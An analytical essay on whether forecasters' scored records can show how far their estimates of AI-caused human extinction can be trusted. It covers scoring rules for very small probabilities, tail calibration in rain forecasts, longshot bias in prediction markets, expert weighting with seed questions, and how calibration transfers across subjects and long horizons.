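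Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock's example and reply that extinction by AI is far more unusual. They argue that the comparisons people have tried, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems too strong for the industrial revolution, which is at least evidence about how fast a technology can change a society. But they are right that these comparisons hardly bear on loss of control. They also describe uniqueness as a matter of degree, which makes the dispute easier to resolve because we can ask how quickly a forecaster's accuracy declines as questions become less familiar.

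We could use a record on novel questions to answer that only if someone other than the forecaster had labeled the questions as novel before they resolved, because almost any event can be made to look familiar or unprecedented afterwards. The record would also need to show discrimination among the novel questions, since a forecaster could be calibrated on them as Ana was, by giving every question the same probability.

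It would also help to know how much her calibration varies from subject to subject. Suppose we have her record on ten unfamiliar subjects, and the share of events she called 10% likely that actually happened ranges from 5% on one subject to 20% on another. If an eleventh subject is like a random addition to the ten, the chance that its share falls outside that range is only 2 in 11. That would be enough for the calibration argument, because its conclusion is modest. The sample is made up of subjects rather than single questions, so it doesn't matter that nobody has ever scored a forecast of extinction.

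This reasoning requires the eleventh subject to be like a random addition to the ten, but extinction by AI differs from them in ways that could affect her accuracy. Questions on the ten subjects resolve, so she has had the chance to learn from her mistakes, and they probably have shorter horizons. And if her extinction estimate is closer to 0.1% than to 10%, her 10% forecasts are not the relevant ones to check.

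## What a record can show about very small probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even if someone compiled a record of forecasts at 1% and below, we could not use the scores to decide whom to trust. They imagine forecaster A, who gives AI extinction a 1% chance, and forecaster B, who gives it one in a million. A has the better record, but could have earned it by being slightly better on everyday events while overestimating rare ones by orders of magnitude. They say that no scoring rule penalizes this error enough. They support the claim with a thought experiment and conclude that systematic overestimation of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

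That conclusion is too strong. The calculation is sound for the case it assumes, but real tournaments differ in a way that greatly reduces the number of forecasts needed.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

F and G forecast two different sets of events. In each set the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster knows the true probability of every event in her set. F always states it. G states it too, except that she never goes below a floor, ε, which is 1% in the example. If the true chance is 0.2%, G says 1%. F is the better forecaster by construction, and the question is how many forecasts from each we would have to score to have a 95% chance of seeing F ahead. A footnote gives the reasoning:

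1. G's floor matters only for events with a true chance below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total.
2. On those events, F's expected score is better by an amount of the order of ε with the log score and ε² with the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is therefore of the order of ε² or ε³.
4. Luck makes the score on a single question vary a good deal, with a variance of about 0.1. The average over N questions then has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N).
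5. F's advantage stands out only if this standard deviation is much smaller than the advantage, so N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴ with the log score and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score.

With ε at 0.01, that means a hundred million forecasts for the log score and a trillion for the Brier score. The footnote leaves out constant factors, which would raise these numbers to about two billion and two trillion.

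Nearly all of this burden comes from luck on questions where G's floor makes no difference. If several events that F correctly called 80% likely don't happen, her score gets worse and G's doesn't, because G is answering other questions. But competitors in a tournament mostly answer the same questions. F and G would then give the same probability for every event above 1% and get the same score for it, so luck on those events wouldn't affect the difference between their scores.

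Only the events below 1% would separate them. Take one with a true chance of p. If it doesn't happen, F's log score is better than G's by about ε − p. If it does happen, F's is worse by ln(ε/p). Averaging over all the questions, including those where the gap is zero, gives

mean gap per question ≈ ε²/4

standard deviation of the gap ≈ ε/2

For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the mean gap has to be about 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average, so

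N ≈ (1.645 × (ε/2) ÷ (ε²/4))² ≈ 11/ε²

With ε at 0.01, this is about 110,000 questions, roughly a thousandth of the original figure. Only about 1,100 of them concern events with a true chance below 1%. The other 109,000 don't help distinguish the forecasters, so an organiser could leave them out.

The Brier score benefits even more than the log score when both forecasters answer the same questions. Its mean gap is ε³/3 and the standard deviation is about ε²/√3, so the number of questions needed is about 8/ε², or 80,000 instead of a trillion. It now does about as well as the log score, though it looked ten thousand times worse before this change.

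### Checking the low forecasts directly

G's error is also mild. The true chances of the events below her floor average 0.5%, so her 1% is typically about twice the true chance. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about someone like A, whose 1% might be ten thousand times too high. An error that large is much easier to find, even without a second forecaster.

A's 1% forecasts can be tested by counting how many of the events happened. If their true chances averaged 1% or more, the probability that none of 299 independent events would happen is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. So 299 such forecasts with no event are enough to reject A's figure at the usual 5% level. If the true chance was one in a million each time, A would almost certainly fail this test. For another small probability p, the test needs roughly 3/p forecasts.

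| Stated probability | Independent forecasts, with no event, needed to reject it as too high |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% | 787 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| one in a million | about 3 million |

Showing that a very low forecast is right is much harder than showing that a higher one is wrong. To confirm B's forecast of one in a million, we would have to rule out every higher rate, which takes at least about three million forecasts with no event. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, there would be a 95% chance of at least one event in three million forecasts, so B would usually fail the test despite being right.

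However, we can decide between A and B without confirming either number. Suppose they answer 299 questions of this kind, with A saying 1% for each and B saying one in a million. If none of the events happens, that result is about 20 times as likely under B's estimate as under A's. If exactly one happens, that result is about 500 times as likely under A's estimate as under B's. A few hundred questions are enough because the two estimates are so far apart.

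Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that someone could win tournaments while being badly wrong about probabilities below 1%. A forecaster's overall rank or average score is almost no evidence of how accurate her smallest probabilities are, because her other forecasts determine nearly all of it. Samotsvety's two wins, for example, are no evidence of the team's accuracy below 1%. A human forecaster's record also can't test probabilities below about 0.1%, because she would have to answer thousands of independent questions at that level. An AI system could answer that many.

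But much of the disagreement about AI lies above that level. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If events that people give a 3% chance tend to happen much less often than that, about a hundred independent forecasts at 3% could reveal it. As in the previous section, the difficulty is that those questions would have to resemble the extinction question in whatever way affects accuracy.

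### How weather forecasters check their extremes

Meteorologists have a similar problem with extreme rain, and their experience partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A rain forecast can be a distribution, which gives a probability to every possible amount. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a theorem by Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, the part that covers extreme amounts. Roughly, changing a forecast far enough out in the tail hardly affects its expected score. Allen and colleagues prove that combining several scoring rules doesn't help. They conclude that we need to check extremes by means other than scores, and propose a form of calibration for this.

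To use it, choose a high threshold, such as 15 millimetres of rain in a day, and make two checks.

The check on *occurrence* compares how often the rain exceeded the threshold with how often the forecasts implied it would:

occurrence ratio = number of days above the threshold ÷ sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it

A ratio above one means that the forecasts understated the chance of heavy rain. This applies Höltgen's condition, that the probabilities should add up to the number of events, to extreme events only.

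The check on *severity* uses only the days that exceeded the threshold, and tests whether the excess was as large as forecast. Suppose the forecast gives a one in ten chance that rain will exceed 40 millimetres if it exceeds 15. Then about a tenth of the days with more than 15 millimetres should have more than 40. A forecaster can pass the occurrence check and fail this one. She might predict the right number of very wet days but underestimate the worst of them because she can't tell which days are the most dangerous.

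Forecasts are tail calibrated if they come ever closer to passing both checks as the threshold rises. A common form of ordinary calibration requires only that outcomes fall in each part of the forecast distribution as often as they should overall. Allen and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee tail calibration. Errors in opposite directions can cancel over the full range without cancelling at the extremes. A stricter form does guarantee tail calibration, but it requires outcomes to match the distribution after each particular forecast, which is hard to verify in practice.

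They tested the method on 81,548 one-day forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. Two sets of forecasts came from the same weather model, corrected with different statistical distributions. The version with a logistic distribution scored about 1% better overall than the version with a generalized extreme value distribution, which statisticians designed for extremes, but it was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain. The other version was well calibrated both overall and for heavy rain, so someone choosing a forecast for flood warnings by overall score would have picked the wrong one.

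So Narayanan and Kapoor are right about scores, but a direct count can still reveal a fault that scores miss. The highest threshold in the rain study was 15 millimetres, and about 0.5% of earlier measurements exceeded it. At that rate, a set of this size would contain around 400 very wet days to check the forecasts against.

The rain forecaster also has an advantage that the AI forecaster may lack, because light and heavy rain lie on one scale. If a method remains accurate as the threshold rises, there is some reason to trust it a little beyond the wettest day on record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of asteroid risk partly because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters could also put AI accidents on a scale by giving probabilities for ten, a thousand and a million deaths. But if extinction resulted from a sudden loss of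 control, we might learn little about it from smaller accidents.

### Why quiet periods favour low estimates

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Nuño Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, describes another way records mislead. If a pandemic or other large catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will happen once in fifty years on average. Until it does, forecasters who say 2% will have worse records than those who say roughly zero.

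If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance that it doesn't happen in 30 years is 0.98³⁰, or 55%. In that case, a forecaster who said 2% every year would get a total log penalty of 0.61, while one who said 0.1% would get 0.03. So thirty years of scoring would more often than not rank the worse forecaster first.

A catastrophe would more than erase the lead that the 0.1% forecaster builds up over the 2% forecaster in quiet years. Under the logarithmic score, the 2% forecaster's penalty would be 3.9 and the 0.1% forecaster's would be 6.9. It would take more than 150 quiet years to offset that difference, or about 94 under the Brier score. But the programme that identified the first superforecasters began only in 2011, so records of this kind are short. Even if the yearly risk were 2%, there would be a 74% chance of no catastrophe in fifteen years.

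The bias shrinks when a record covers many unrelated dangers. If there are fifty, each with a 2% yearly risk, about one will strike each year on average, and the chance that none will strike in three years is less than 5%. A forecaster who dismisses all fifty will probably be proved wrong quickly. Covering many dangers doesn't help if they tend to strike together, as wars and financial crises sometimes do, because then they also tend to be absent at the same time.

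Nobody can use a forecasting record to correct an estimate of extinction risk that is too low, because no one would be left to record the extinction. A forecaster who always answered "zero" would therefore keep a perfect score on such questions.

On four extinction questions in the XPT, participants gave a probability of zero 31 times, and 25 of those answers came from superforecasters. Some may have been rounding down from a tiny number. But no amount of evidence from past questions could justify an exact zero, and it is a little worrying that the people with the best records gave most of these answers.

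A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster who is unsure of a probability for stating the *average* of the probabilities she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a footnote, but they argue that she has an incentive to choose the higher end of her range, because the log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. They are only partly right, because the average can be far above the value she considers most likely without overstating the risk. Suppose she is 90% sure that a risk is one in a million but thinks there is a 10% chance that she has misunderstood the situation and the risk is 10%. She should then say 1%. If her doubts are well judged, 1% of the events she forecasts in this way will happen.

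### What the low end of existing records looks like

Few records contain many low forecasts, partly because the people who write questions avoid them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, list a "non-extreme base rate" among the main qualities of a good question, since forecasts near 0% or 100% reveal little about who is skilled. When they built a system to write questions automatically, they planned to discard as too trivial any question that a simple forecaster put below 2% or above 98%, and kept such questions only because there were so few. About 29% of their 1,499 questions resolved "yes", close to the roughly 30% for yes-or-no questions that people write for the forecasting site Metaculus. These choices are sensible for comparing forecasters in general but leave out most of the questions that would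 help us judge an extinction estimate.

The best-known evidence on superforecasters comes from Good Judgment Inc, the company that sells their forecasts. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski 2021) compared 219 of them with 14,179 users of the company's public site, Good Judgment Open, on 108 questions. When the public users gave probabilities near zero, averaging 0.4%, the events happened 6.5% of the time, about sixteen times as often as stated. The superforecasters were not overconfident in this way. Their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the public users. Karvetski concludes that clients can take a superforecaster's probability at "face value".

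That is fair advice for a forecast of 40%, but an average error of 1.4 points is larger than a 1% forecast. The average covers the whole range of probabilities, so the error near zero could be much smaller. Still, we can't tell from it whether events that superforecasters call 1% likely happen 0.1%, 1% or 2% of the time.

The sample is also smaller than it appears. The two groups made 167,622 forecasts on only 108 questions, an average of more than 1,500 per question, so one surprising event makes hundreds of near-zero forecasts wrong together. This clustering could have exaggerated the public users' error, and it could equally have hidden an error by the superforecasters. Even if each question had supplied one independent event with a true chance of 1%, there would be a 34% chance that none of them happened, and a forecaster who had put every event at zero would then have looked perfect.

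Other platforms and tournaments also show some overconfidence at the extremes. In a three-year geopolitical tournament with thousands of forecasters and hundreds of events, people were overconfident by about three points, especially in their most confident forecasts. A commenter in *Is there any information on how well-calibrated the community predictions are* reported that on Metaculus, events that users gave less than about a 20% chance happened more often than predicted, and that forecasts of 1% and 99% were "obviously overconfident". The summary has no sample sizes, so it deserves little weight alone, but it is consistent with Karvetski's result for the public users.

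Prediction markets offer far more data. On Polymarket, people buy tokens that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 3 cents suggests a probability of about 3%. Bettors have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tests whether they still do, using 100.7 million purchases at prices below 10 cents in 576,084 markets.

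The answer depends on how you average the returns. Buyers of these tokens lost 19.35% of their money when all purchases are pooled and 6.3% when every market counts equally. Polymarket also groups related markets into events, such as a presidential election with a separate market for each candidate. When every event counts equally, buyers gained 4.09%. Events with many markets tended to have worse returns, as did the events on which people spent the most.

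The errors look small when measured as probabilities. With each market counted equally, the tokens paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, even though the average return was negative. Both can be true because an error of a given size changes the percentage return more when the price is lower. Suppose that tokens in one market cost 8 cents and pay out 9% of the time, while tokens in another cost 1 cent and pay out 0.5% of the time. On average, the payout rate is a quarter of a percentage point higher than the prices imply. But buyers gain 12.5% in the first market and lose 50% in the second, so the average return is a loss of almost 19%.

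With purchases pooled, the error was 0.23 points the other way. Together with the 19.35% loss, this implies that the average token cost about 1.2 cents and about 1% of tokens paid out. This is good evidence that a crowd's probabilities of around 1% can be roughly right. But the 95% confidence interval for the payout rate runs from about 0.6% to 1.3%, so we can't tell whether these prices were too high or too low. The interval is this wide despite a hundred million purchases because, as with Karvetski's forecasts, the number of independent events matters far more than the number of trades.

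Accuracy at low probabilities also varied by subject. When all purchases were pooled, unlikely political events happened 54% as often as their prices implied, and unlikely financial events 28% as often. Unlikely weather events happened 25% more often than implied, though counting each weather market equally reversed that result. A forecaster who corrected for the bias in one subject could easily become less accurate by applying the same correction to another.

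Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a similar pattern in 353 million trades on Polymarket and its American rival Kalshi. Le compared prices with outcomes in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), fitting

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

If a is close to zero and b is above 1, unlikely events happen less often than their prices suggest. For political contracts on Kalshi with more than a month to run, b was 1.73. If we treat a as zero, a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of about 2%. But Le excluded prices below 5 cents, where a change of one cent has a very large effect on the log-odds, so the study doesn't show whether the pattern continues down to 1%.

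People often estimate a small probability by multiplying several larger ones, and the result may be inaccurate even if each of those is well calibrated. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied sports bets on Kalshi that pay only if several teams in different games all win. These bets cost more than the product of the separate bets' prices, and the excess grew with the number of games, even when the separate prices were almost perfectly calibrated. Moshrefi attributes the excess to a markup on the combined bets, so it may reflect what sellers can charge more than what anyone believes. Any market price may differ from what people believe, since some buyers may simply enjoy a bet at long odds.

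The public users of forecasting sites thus gave unlikely events too little probability, while market prices often implied too much. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that extinction estimates are too high, and market prices for politics lend that some support. But giving an extinction estimate is more like stating a probability near zero with no money at stake, and the evidence suggests that people who do that tend to go too low. There doesn't seem to be a general bias at low probabilities that anyone could use to correct an extinction estimate.

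### Percentages and odds

Estimates of a small probability can also depend heavily on how one asks for them. Alongside the XPT, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the organisers gave people from the same sample examples of low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become US president. They then asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

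The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. Either could have a large effect. Someone who answers in percentages may think only of whole numbers, so the smallest nonzero answer that occurs to her is 1%, and she behaves just like G. Someone who has just read the odds of being struck by lightning or of a newborn becoming president may assume that the answer lies somewhere among them. The lower figure shouldn't be treated as what people really believed, because the survey gives no reason to think that either answer was calibrated, and many respondents probably had no settled view.

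Superforecasters use probabilities all the time, so their estimates would presumably shift much less. But even a shift of one order of magnitude, far smaller than the public's, would lower their median from 0.38% to 0.04%. Their scored records can't rule out such a shift, because questions with probabilities in the usual range don't show how someone chooses between 1 in 300 and 1 in 3,000.

After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute listed finding better ways to ask for low probabilities among its next steps. A commenter in *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggested measuring how well each participant handles small probabilities, then recalculating the tournament's results without those who do it badly. Part of this would be easy. The organisers could ask about hundreds of rare events with known frequencies, have half the participants answer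 in percentages and the other half in odds, and see which answers were more accurate. That would at least show whether someone who says 0.4% can tell it apart from 0.04%.

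## Whether calibration carries over to new subjects and longer horizons

The calibration argument depends on transfer, which means that forecasting skill persists when the subject or time horizon changes. Researchers have measured transfer in several settings, though never across a gap as wide as that between elections and human extinction. Risk analysts have relied on it for decades, in a method that uses people's answers to checkable questions to decide how much to trust their answers to uncheckable ones.

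### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The method is Roger Cooke's "classical model", which combines experts' judgments when data can't settle a question. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Each expert answers the client's questions, called target questions, whose answers nobody knows. Each expert also answers seed questions, usually about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't.

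Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, outline the scoring. In its usual form it goes like this:

1. For each question, the expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The values mark out four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
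2. The analyst counts how many seed answers fell in each interval. If sᵢ is the share that fell in interval i and pᵢ is the share expected, the analyst computes 2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) for n seeds. A chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom then gives the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's probabilities were right. This is her calibration score, which Cooke calls "statistical accuracy".
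3. The information score measures how narrow her ranges are. It is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the whole span of plausible answers that interval i covers.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to the product.
5. For each target question, the analyst averages the experts' distributions using these weights.

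With ten seeds, the calibration score falls quickly as more answers land outside the expert's 90% range.

| Seed answers in the four intervals | Outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

Suppose plausible answers run from 0 to 100. One expert typically gives 30, 50 and 70 as her three values, which gives her an information score of 0.55, and her seeds fall as in the top row. Another typically gives 40, 50 and 60, which gives him an information score of 1.15, but his seeds fall as in the bottom row. Her product is about 0.46 and his is about 0.002, so she gets over 200 times his weight.

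Real experts differ even more in calibration. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate. The studies recruited specialists in the relevant field, so credentials alone are a poor guide to calibration.

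### Whether the weights work on other questions

In 32 of the 33 studies, the weighted combination beat a simple average of the experts. But this comparison used the same seeds that had determined the weights, which gave the weighted combination an unfair advantage. Testing on the targets would be ideal, but analysts rarely learn the answers. Researchers therefore compute the weights from some of the seeds and test the combination on the rest.

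Robert Clemen did this in 2008 with 14 early studies, setting aside one seed at a time. The weighted combination won in nine, but if the methods were equally good, it would win at least that many about a fifth of the time. Cooke objected that removing a single seed biases the test. For example, if two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of heads, and half of the tosses come up heads, they deserve equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If we remove one tail, the remaining tosses favour the 80% expert by four to one. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head instead lowers the forecast for heads to 32%.

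Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) instead tried every way of dividing the seeds in 62 studies into a training set and a test set. The weighted combination did better in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke applied the same approach to their 33 later studies, putting 80% of the seeds in the training set, and the weighted combination did better in 26. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be 0.001. Across training sets of every size, the weighted combination did better in 23 studies, which is still more than luck would easily explain.

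A record carries over to other questions within a field, though much of the advantage disappears. The weighted combination's overall score was about 3.4 times the simple average's on the seed questions used to set the weights, but only about 1.4 times on other seed questions. In one study, of experts in San Diego, the weighted combination did worse than the simple average for every size of training set.

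The remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out seed questions, the weighted combination had about twice the information of the simple average but only three-quarters of its calibration score. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small, since experts' calibration scores often differ by several orders of magnitude. Still, choosing people by their records made the answers more precise but no better calibrated than the simple average.

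*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) explains that Cooke draws seed questions from the experts' own field. A seed question is useful only if answering it takes the same knowledge and habits of judgment as answering the target question. A volcanologist might be well calibrated about gas emissions but overconfident about elections. The people who rely most openly on scored records therefore don't use records from unrelated fields, which favours the critics of the calibration argument.

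However, seeds don't need to have the same horizon as the targets. One of the 33 studies asked ten experts about ice sheets and sea-level rise over this century, and weighted them by their performance on 11 seeds whose answers were already available. That is much like asking AI forecasters about 2100 and weighting them by their performance on questions that resolve this year. The result is a reason for caution, because the weighted combination scored about 12% lower than the simple average on seeds set aside for testing.

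To test calibration on AI extinction, we would need seed questions about AI, preferably about how AI systems cause harm and how well people control them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasting human-level AI "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". Some questions about AI resolve, such as those about benchmark scores, but a forecaster could be good at those and still misjudge the chance that people lose control of an AI system.

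### What carries over to a new subject

Superforecasters' accuracy persists from year to year. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year. If rank had depended only on luck, about 2% would have stayed. Some of the persistence may have come from the teams the organisers put them in, and the questions were similar in kind each year. But those questions covered many countries and topics, so the skill can't have been knowledge of a single country or topic.

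Some traits associated with accurate forecasting would probably transfer to AI better than others. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which covers the tournament research that identified superforecasters, reports that the best forecasters were more intelligent and open-minded, knew more about politics, and spent more time deliberating and updating. Intelligence and open-mindedness should also help with forecasts about AI. Knowledge of politics will help less, and frequent updating helps only if informative news keeps arriving.

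People tend to be most overconfident on the hardest questions, less so on easier ones, and underconfident on very easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. In a record that mixes hard and easy questions, the two errors can cancel, so a forecaster can look well calibrated overall while being overconfident on the hard ones. Part of the effect may be an artefact of sorting questions by how many people got them right, since the "hard" group will then include questions that sensible people got wrong through bad luck.

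AI extinction is surely a hard question, so the hard–easy effect suggests that forecasters are too confident about it. But they could be overconfident in either direction, since someone who says 0.4% is 99.6% sure that extinction won't happen, and someone who says 95% is nearly sure that it will. Correcting for the effect would move both estimates towards the middle, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

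Training experiments test transfer more directly, because the experimenter can teach calibration on one task and measure it on another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each, with thorough feedback after every session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions gave the same pattern. This speed suggests that people mostly learned to adjust the numbers they stated, for example by saying 70% where they would have said 80%. Such an adjustment helps on another task if they are equally overconfident there, but otherwise it hurts.

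A newer study, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2024), is more encouraging. In it, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The paper suggests that such training can generalise across domains. But football results arrive every week, so this is evidence of transfer only to a subject with plenty of feedback.

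*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a perfectly rational forecaster should always expect to be calibrated if she learns each outcome before making her next forecast. Without that feedback, she should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards them as independent. Suppose she gives each of twenty AI milestones a 50% chance because she thinks progress is equally likely to continue or stall. If it continues, 80% of the milestones will happen, and if it stalls, 20% will. Her forecasts are reasonable, but she will look badly miscalibrated either way. With feedback, she would see from the first few milestones whether progress was continuing and adjust her later forecasts.

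Questions about one subject often share an unknown like this, so a forecaster's errors about AI may all run in the same direction.

### Longer horizons

Most questions in the tournaments that identified superforecasters closed within six months, whereas many extinction estimates run to 2100. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found little he could use. Old forecasts were often too vague to check. One from 1964, for example, predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. There was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether the questions were hard or easy. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of past forecasts and found its results hard to learn from too.

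Muehlhauser did find one hopeful sign in the tournament data. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and they were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods. But this measures discrimination, not calibration, and 2100 is about seventy times as far away as 375 days.

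Other evidence on horizons is mixed. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that when staff at the funder Open Philanthropy made forecasts about their grants, the longer-range forecasts were no less accurate. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* (Dickens, 2025) cites an analysis in which Metaculus forecasts got less accurate as the horizon lengthened. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the horizon, because people may choose easier or harder questions when they look further ahead.

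The best evidence comes from questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 and could finally score in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The questions were about matters that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, along with 40 about secessions and border changes. Some forecasters were subject specialists and the others were well-educated generalists. The table compares their Brier scores with the scores from always forecasting the rate at which the events actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

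| Subject | Horizon | Events that happened | Stating that frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

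Errors grew with the horizon in both subjects, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear questions. Part of that growth is unavoidable, since an event that happens 12% of the time is harder to forecast than one that happens 2% of the time. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists still had half the error they would have had by simply stating how often the event happens. On borders, forecasters had hardly any advantage over that method by then, and specialists did no better than generalists.

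Calibration carried over better than discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Across all horizons, the calibration error was 0.002 or 0.003 for every group in both subjects, which corresponds to a typical gap of about five percentage points between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. The nuclear specialists did better than the generalists because they were better at telling the countries apart. They gave an average probability of 72% to the 25-year nuclear events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%.

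People remained roughly calibrated on forecasts that ran for up to 25 years, which supports the calibration argument. But calibration is fairly easy when most events are unlikely and don't happen. The scale also moved in steps of ten points, and the organisers told people to round very small chances down to zero, so 65% of answers were zero. The study therefore can't show how well anyone distinguishes 1% from 5%. The nuclear results also depend on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues describe the questions as easy ones in a placid period of history.

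In 1997 they also asked about nuclear war, which is closer to the extinction question because no nuclear weapon had been used in combat since 1945. The nuclear specialists, who had the better record on which countries would get the bomb, gave a 5% chance of one being used in combat within ten years. The generalists gave 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better again. If one had been, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record hardly helps in estimating the long-range risk.

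### A model with two kinds of bias

The evidence suggests that some of a forecaster's errors follow her everywhere and others belong to a subject. A simple model keeps them apart by using log-odds:

stated log-odds = calibrated log-odds + general bias + subject bias

The calibrated log-odds are those that match how often such events happen. The general bias is the same for everything the forecaster predicts, while the subject bias takes a new value for each subject. For AI extinction, we can count any error from the long horizon as part of the subject bias.

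A long record on other subjects reveals the general bias, because the subject biases average out. It reveals nothing about the bias on a new subject. Write G for the standard deviation of the general bias across forecasters and S for that of the subject bias across subjects. If both average zero and we have plenty of scored questions on each of k other subjects, then after we correct for what the record shows, the variance of her remaining bias on a new subject is

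S² + 1/(1/G² + k/S²)

As k grows, the second term shrinks to zero but S² stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that G and S are both 1, so each bias usually multiplies or divides the odds by less than about 2.7. Suppose also that the forecaster says 5% and that her record shows no general bias to correct.

| Subjects in her record | Standard deviation of her bias | 95% range for the calibrated probability |
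|---|---|---|
| none | 1.41 | 0.3% to 46% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.5% to 37% |
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.7% to 29% |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 0.7% to 27% |

Even an unlimited forecasting record on other subjects leaves a range of 0.7% to 27% for AI extinction risk. Most of the improvement comes from the first few subjects, so a thousandth question about politics adds almost nothing.

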